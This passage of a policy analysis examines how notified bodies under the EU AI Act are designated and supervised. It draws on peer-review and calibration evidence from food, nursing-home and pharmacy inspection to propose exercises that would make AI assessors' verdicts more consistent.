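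If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the designation is justified. This gives it more power over disputed designations than it has under device law, where the home country can insist on designating the applicant. But a sound objection depends on good information, and under the AI Act other countries may have to judge an applicant that no outsider has visited.

The Commission must also investigate if there is reason to doubt a designated body's competence. It can ask the home country to take corrective measures, including suspending or withdrawing the designation, and can act itself if the country does not. Device law has a similar procedure and also lets the Commission send a joint team to examine a specific concern. Both procedures depend on someone first noticing that a body is weak.

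Device law could still lead to joint assessment of bodies that assess AI. In the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council provide for a single application and a "unified assessment procedure" for bodies that work under both the AI Act and a Section A product law, if the product law sets up such a procedure. Since device law requires a joint team, outside experts would probably examine a device body's competence in AI during the same assessment. In the preamble, however, the Parliament and Council also tell the authorities to respect one another's responsibilities, so the team might look only at the device requirements.

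This route would not cover a body that assesses only biometric systems. Bodies that assess medical devices could also lose it if the European Commission's December 2025 proposal moves those devices out of Section A and the final text does not keep the single application for them.

### Quality and capacity

Strict checks on assessors can leave too few of them. Only 18 bodies held a designation under the Medical Device Regulation in December 2020, five months before it began to apply. The European Commission found that there were too few bodies to meet demand in the first years. Legislators later extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because of this shortage and partly because of the pandemic. The stricter checks therefore helped keep some devices on sale longer under certificates from the old, less demanding system.

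Closing a body also harms manufacturers whose products are sound. Lithuania lost its only notified body in 2013. Maxwell explains that when a body loses its designation, its certificates become invalid, and manufacturers can sell only the batches already released until another body certifies the product. Suspension is milder because existing certificates remain valid, although manufacturers generally cannot extend them to new products.

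The shortage of device bodies has since eased, and the Commission now considers their capacity comparable to that under the old directives. The loss of capacity was therefore large but mostly temporary. The gain in quality may last longer, but nobody has measured whether it led to fewer unsafe devices or more consistent verdicts. I expect the gain is real, because the 2013 audits found major faults in about half the countries, and some of those faults were in the review of clinical evidence, which directly affects patients' safety.

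For AI, time is the main argument against requiring a full joint assessment before designation. If a body applied in December 2026 and took 745 days, as the most recent device body did, it would be designated in December 2028. By then, the rules for biometric systems would have applied for a year, and those for AI in products for more than four months. Experts would also be scarce. Each device team needs two from other countries, and the number of experts a country contributes does not necessarily match the number of bodies it has. According to the European Parliament's summary of the December 2025 device proposal, the Commission could charge fees for assessing and monitoring notified bodies. These fees might pay for more inspectors, but they would also add to small bodies' costs.

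National authorities could instead designate AI bodies first and invite a joint team within about a year. The voluntary audits of 2013 worked this way, and teams completed 22 in 12 months. A weak body could issue bad certificates before the team arrived, so the authority would need to be ready to have those certificates reassessed, as some authorities did after the device audits.

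## Does peer review make assessors more alike?

Peer review can make assessors more alike if they judge the same cases separately and then discuss where they differed. The best evidence comes from restaurant inspectors in and around Seattle, whose verdicts became somewhat more consistent after four months of such reviews, though large differences remained. European regulators who review each other mostly examine procedures instead of verdicts, and nobody seems to have measured whether this makes their verdicts more consistent. Assessors can also agree on a wrong answer, so an exercise for AI assessors would need some cases with known faults.

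### The King County trial

Restaurant inspectors in King County, Washington, usually work alone, and some are much stricter than others. Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021) report in *Improving the reliability of food safety disclosure* that when the county moved inspectors to new areas, each one's average score stayed close to its old level. The differences in scores therefore came mostly from the inspectors, not the restaurants.

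In 2014 the county's health department and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, began a randomised trial of peer review. Before then, the evidence for peer review in government consisted mainly of a few case studies, as Ho noted in *Does peer review work?* (2017). Half the inspectors, chosen at random, joined the programme and the other half worked as before. For 16 weeks, those in the programme spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague.

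*Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017) reports that pairs of inspectors visited full-service restaurants outside both members' usual areas and took turns leading. Each inspector scored the violations independently before comparing notes. At weekly meetings, the group discussed the rules that had caused the most disagreement, and the department wrote guidance and training on them.

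Pairs of food inspectors cited major items differently in 60% of inspections, even though they saw identical conditions and agreed about the food risks (Ho and Elias, 2019, in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*). In one restaurant, two inspectors watched staff make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. Because an inspection covers many items, pairs can differ this often even if they agree on almost every item. If pairs agreed 97% of the time on each of 30 major items, and the items were independent, the pairs would differ on at least one item in about 60% of inspections (1 − 0.97³⁰).

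The programme also led inspectors to cite 17–19% more violations when they worked alone. Ho reports that most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously cited few violations, so the gap between strict and lenient inspectors narrowed. But Ho and Elias acknowledge that substantial differences remained.

Random assignment makes it likely that the programme caused these changes, although Ho and Elias helped design it and Elias managed the county's food programme. The trial is weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody knew how many violations each restaurant really had. It also tested the paired visits, the meetings and the guidance together, so their separate effects are unknown.

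The county then extended peer review to all its food inspectors, at monthly or bimonthly intervals. Elias estimated this would raise each inspector's time for training and similar work from 145 to 189 hours a year, or from 7% to 9% of working time. Managers had feared staff would resent criticism from colleagues, but many staff members said they enjoyed learning from one another.

But after King County began posting ratings in restaurant windows in 2017, inspectors cited fewer critical violations. Independent observers, who did not report to the restaurants, saw no matching improvement in food handling. Restaurants now had more to lose from a bad inspection, which probably made inspectors more reluctant to cite violations. Notified bodies' clients have even more to lose, and they pay the bodies' fees, so peer review might help notified bodies less than it helped the county's inspectors.

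### Which features would work for AI

Independent scoring is the easiest feature to copy. An assessor who sees another's verdict first may agree only out of reluctance to object, so each should record a verdict and reasons before any discussion. A notified body could start now by having two of its own reviewers judge some files separately, but this would not show how it differs from other bodies.

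Paired visits are harder to arrange between notified bodies, because the bodies compete for clients and a provider can apply to only one of them. Such visits are also less necessary for AI, because several bodies can test identical copies of a system from their own offices, whereas two food inspectors must visit the same kitchen on the same day to see the same food.

Guidance based on actual disagreements may be the most valuable feature. One of King County's sessions dealt with a rule that lets restaurants keep some food without refrigeration for up to four hours. Elias's training material splits the rule into five requirements and states how much discretion inspectors have on each. Inspectors must always enforce the four-hour limit for using or discarding the food, but they have some discretion over how detailed the restaurant's written procedures must be. Notified bodies could treat training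 data similarly, for example by agreeing that a provider must always report error rates by age group but letting each assessor judge how many people each group should contain.

Ashwood and colleagues found that across 378 paired inspections in King County, inspectors agreed more often about critical violations than about minor ones. The county therefore based its restaurant ratings only on critical violations. Notified bodies can't ignore a legal requirement just because they disagree about it, but they can write guidance first for the requirements they disagree about most.

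### How European authorities review one another

European regulators have several kinds of peer review, but most of them stop short of comparing verdicts:

| Arrangement | What the participants examine | Do they judge the same product separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer evaluation of accreditation bodies | Management, procedures and technical competence | No |
| Peer review of authorities for device notified bodies | How each authority supervises its bodies | No |
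| Benchmarking of medicines agencies | Systems and processes, against agreed indicators | No |
| Peer review of cybersecurity certification authorities | A questionnaire, documents and interviews on site | No |
| Coordination groups of notified bodies | Shared questions about the rules | Not normally |

Accreditation has the most developed system of peer review. Each country's accreditation body checks the organisations that test and certify products, and accreditation bodies from other countries check it in turn. EA (2026), the European network of these bodies, explains that national authorities must accept certificates from organisations accredited by its signatories. A country therefore relies on peer review whenever it accepts such a certificate from abroad.

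Eleven experts from other accreditation bodies reviewed the management systems, procedures and technical competence of Britain's accreditation body, UKAS. UKAS describes the findings as overwhelmingly positive. In such an evaluation, the experts examine the body that examines the assessors, who in turn examine products. The experts could find an accreditation body's procedures excellent even if two assessors it supervises disagree about the same face recognition system.

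EA had 44 signatories in 2025. It carried out more evaluations that year but spent fewer working days on them, because they covered fewer fields. In its annual report, EA says the system, including compulsory peer evaluation, has "consistently ensured confidence, coherence, and mutual recognition". EA was defending the system while the EU considered changing the law behind it, and it did not support this claim with any measure of how often assessors agree.

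Device law requires the authorities that supervise notified bodies to take part in a peer review every three years, normally alongside joint teams' site inspections. The reviewers may discover that an authority overlooks weak clinical assessments. But they examine the authority's supervision and do not ask several notified bodies to assess the same device.

Since the mid-2000s, national medicines agencies have benchmarked one another by sending assessors to visit each agency and score how it organises work such as licensing, inspections and drug safety. Formal disputes between agencies became much rarer over the same period, but this has other likely causes, so benchmarking may have contributed little.

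The EU's newer rules for cybersecurity certification, published on EUR-Lex, similarly require every peer review to include a self-assessment questionnaire, a document review and a site visit with interviews.

### The AI Act's coordination group

Coordination groups seem a better place to compare verdicts, because their members are the assessors themselves. Notified bodies for medical devices already have such a group. So do those for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, and EA (2026) lists their group among its stakeholders. Members can discuss a difficult rule and agree on an interpretation, but they may not notice that they apply it differently unless they first judge the same case separately.

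Article 38 of the AI Act requires a similar group for AI. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 38* page, the Commission must set up the group and ensure that it works properly. Each notifying authority must ensure that its notified bodies take part, directly or through representatives. The Commission must also arrange for notifying authorities to exchange knowledge. The article does not require anyone to measure agreement or compare verdicts, though its wording seems broad enough to allow both.

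Article 38 has applied since August 2025, but the group does not appear to be working yet, which is unsurprising because few if any notified bodies exist to join it.

The notifying authorities have made slightly more progress. In *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, the AI Office asked each country to nominate a technical representative to a standing group of these authorities, which will discuss issues concerning notified bodies. The group could commission a comparison of verdicts, but its members do not assess AI systems.

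One advantage of the delay is that the Commission could organise a first comparison before most providers need a certificate, because the rules for biometric systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. Device notified bodies that plan to assess AI could take part without waiting for designation.

### A calibration exercise

Dutch health inspectors have tried something close to what AI assessors would need. Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, asked nursing home inspectors to rate the risk in 16 written cases on a four-point scale. Half the cases concerned pressure ulcers and half the staff's professionalism. Fifteen inspectors later met to rank eight cases by severity. They had to agree on each ranking within 30 minutes and explain their reasons. They then rated 16 new but similar cases on their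 own.

| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, professionalism | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Reliability, pressure ulcers | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Average error, professionalism | 0.26 points too lenient | 0.85 points too strict |
| Average error, pressure ulcers | 0.06 points too lenient | 0.37 points too strict |

Reliability, which here means the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between cases rather than from the inspectors or chance, rose for both subjects. The error is the distance from an answer that former inspectors had agreed on in advance.

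The meeting also revealed habits that scores alone would not explain. Some inspectors never gave the verdict "no risk", and others avoided "very high risk" to build goodwill with the nursing home. Assessors at a notified body could discuss such habits only if someone noticed them first.

Tuijn and colleagues also tested a revised assessment form without training inspectors to use it. The form did not clearly improve reliability, and inspectors who used it differed more in strictness than those who used the old one. Harmonised standards for AI might likewise do less than people hope if assessors never practise applying them together.

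The study was small, and ten of the 25 inspectors did not attend the meeting. There was also no comparison group that judged the new cases without a meeting, so practice may explain part of the improvement. An exercise for AI could avoid this problem. Suppose ten notified bodies took part:

1. An independent organiser prepares 12 anonymised files and gives every body access to the same frozen version of each AI system.
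2. Each body works alone. It records its verdict on each requirement, its reasons, any conditions and the time it took. If it asks for more information, the organiser gives it the same answer as any other body that asks.
3. The organiser measures agreement, using kappa as well as the raw percentage.
4. Five of the bodies discuss the split verdicts and draft guidance, while the other five wait.
5. All ten judge 12 new files separately. The five that waited then join the discussion.

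Ten bodies form 45 pairs. If eight pass a system and two refuse it, 29 of those pairs agree, or 64%. The organiser can average this figure over all the files. Agreement might rise in the second round just because the new files are easier, but this should affect both groups of five. If agreement rises more among the bodies that held the discussion, the discussion probably helped. With so few bodies, the organiser would need several rounds to be confident.

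The first rounds could cover a single requirement, such as the quality of training data. If this took 16 hours per file, each body would spend 192 hours on a round. King County's programme added 44 hours a year per inspector. At that rate, a notified body with 50 assessors would spend 2,200 hours a year. A calibration exercise therefore looks affordable for a large body, though a very small one might need help with the cost.

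### What laboratories already do

Laboratories have long used a similar method called proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same sample, such as water containing a known amount of lead, to many laboratories. Each measures it and reports a result, and the organiser compares the results with a reference value. The usual score is

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / accepted standard deviation

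A laboratory that scores above 3 or below −3 should normally investigate. Suppose a face recognition system has a reference error rate of 4% and the accepted standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points. A notified body that measures 5.6% has a z-score of 3.2 and should look for a fault in its method.

The organiser could run this test twice, first with images it supplies and then with images that each body chooses. If the bodies agree only in the first test, their choice of images probably caused the disagreement in the second. If they disagree in both, they probably also differ in how they run the software or count errors.

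Europe can already check the organisers of proficiency tests against an international standard, and accreditation bodies can join EA's recognition agreement for this field, as Austria's did in 2026 (EA, 2026). But proficiency testing suits measurements better than judgements. It can show that a body measured an error rate badly, but there is no reference value for whether that error rate is "acceptable". That question would have to be addressed by discussing the split verdicts.

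### Mutual leniency

Competitors may go easy on each other in peer review because each expects to be reviewed later. Inspectors in King County became stricter instead, but they were colleagues with no clients to lose. If notified bodies agreed on a lenient interpretation, they would all save work and please their clients.

An independent organiser with no stake in reporting good results would reduce this risk. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, staff lawyers reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or higher courts returned cases. The board used the reviews to measure its own accuracy, and this goal conflicted with correcting errors. The organiser of an AI exercise should therefore not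 have to show that agreement is high or rising.

Planted faults would make leniency easier to detect. For example, the organiser could copy some of the test images into a system's training data, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

A few such faults would not be enough to identify a weak body. Suppose a careful body misses 10% of planted faults and a careless one misses 40%. With four faults, the careless body has a 13% chance of finding them all. With 20 faults over several rounds, the careless body would miss more than four about 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for the careful body. Because bodies may take more care in a test, supervisors should also compare the results with a sample of ordinary files.

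### Agreement on the wrong answer

After their meeting, the Dutch inspectors agreed more and ranked the cases more accurately, but their average verdict became too strict. In AI certification, a similar shift could keep sound products off the market.

A reference answer can also expose errors that look minor on a checklist. In *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures*, a reference inspector certified only one of eight pharmacies in Uganda. District inspectors refused that pharmacy and certified four of the other seven, though they differed from the reference inspector on only one critical item for each of those four. Inspectors from the central authority matched the reference inspector's decisions on all eight.

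Planted faults provide a reference answer for AI, but only for faults the organiser thought of. The organiser should therefore also record minority verdicts and return to them if the system later causes harm. If one body refused software that the other nine passed, the group should consider its reasons carefully before writing guidance against them.

### Confidential files and shared methods

Providers will hesitate to show their files to nine extra notified bodies. Removing the company's name may not help much, because specialists can often recognise a product from its design. The organiser could pay providers who volunteer, use products no longer on sale, or build its own systems with planted faults. A system built for the exercise would protect everyone's secrets, but it might be simpler than a commercial one.

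Another option is to have assessors rate short extracts. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked inspectors of English hospitals to rate the same ten passages from real inspection reports. This method is cheap and reveals little about any hospital. But because someone has already chosen the relevant facts, it tests how assessors judge a problem, not whether they can find it in a long file.

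Notified bodies may also be reluctant to share methods that give them an advantage over competitors. But they can explain why they refused a system without sharing their software or test data, and they should not discuss fees or clients. Keeping separate test data would make them less likely to miss the same faults.

The results for individual bodies are the most sensitive because providers could use them to find a lenient assessor, even though they could also help buyers recognise a careful one. In the first rounds, the organiser could publish only the overall results and give each notifying authority the figures for its own bodies. If an authority learned that one of its bodies kept missing planted faults, it could restrict that body's work before naming it publicly.
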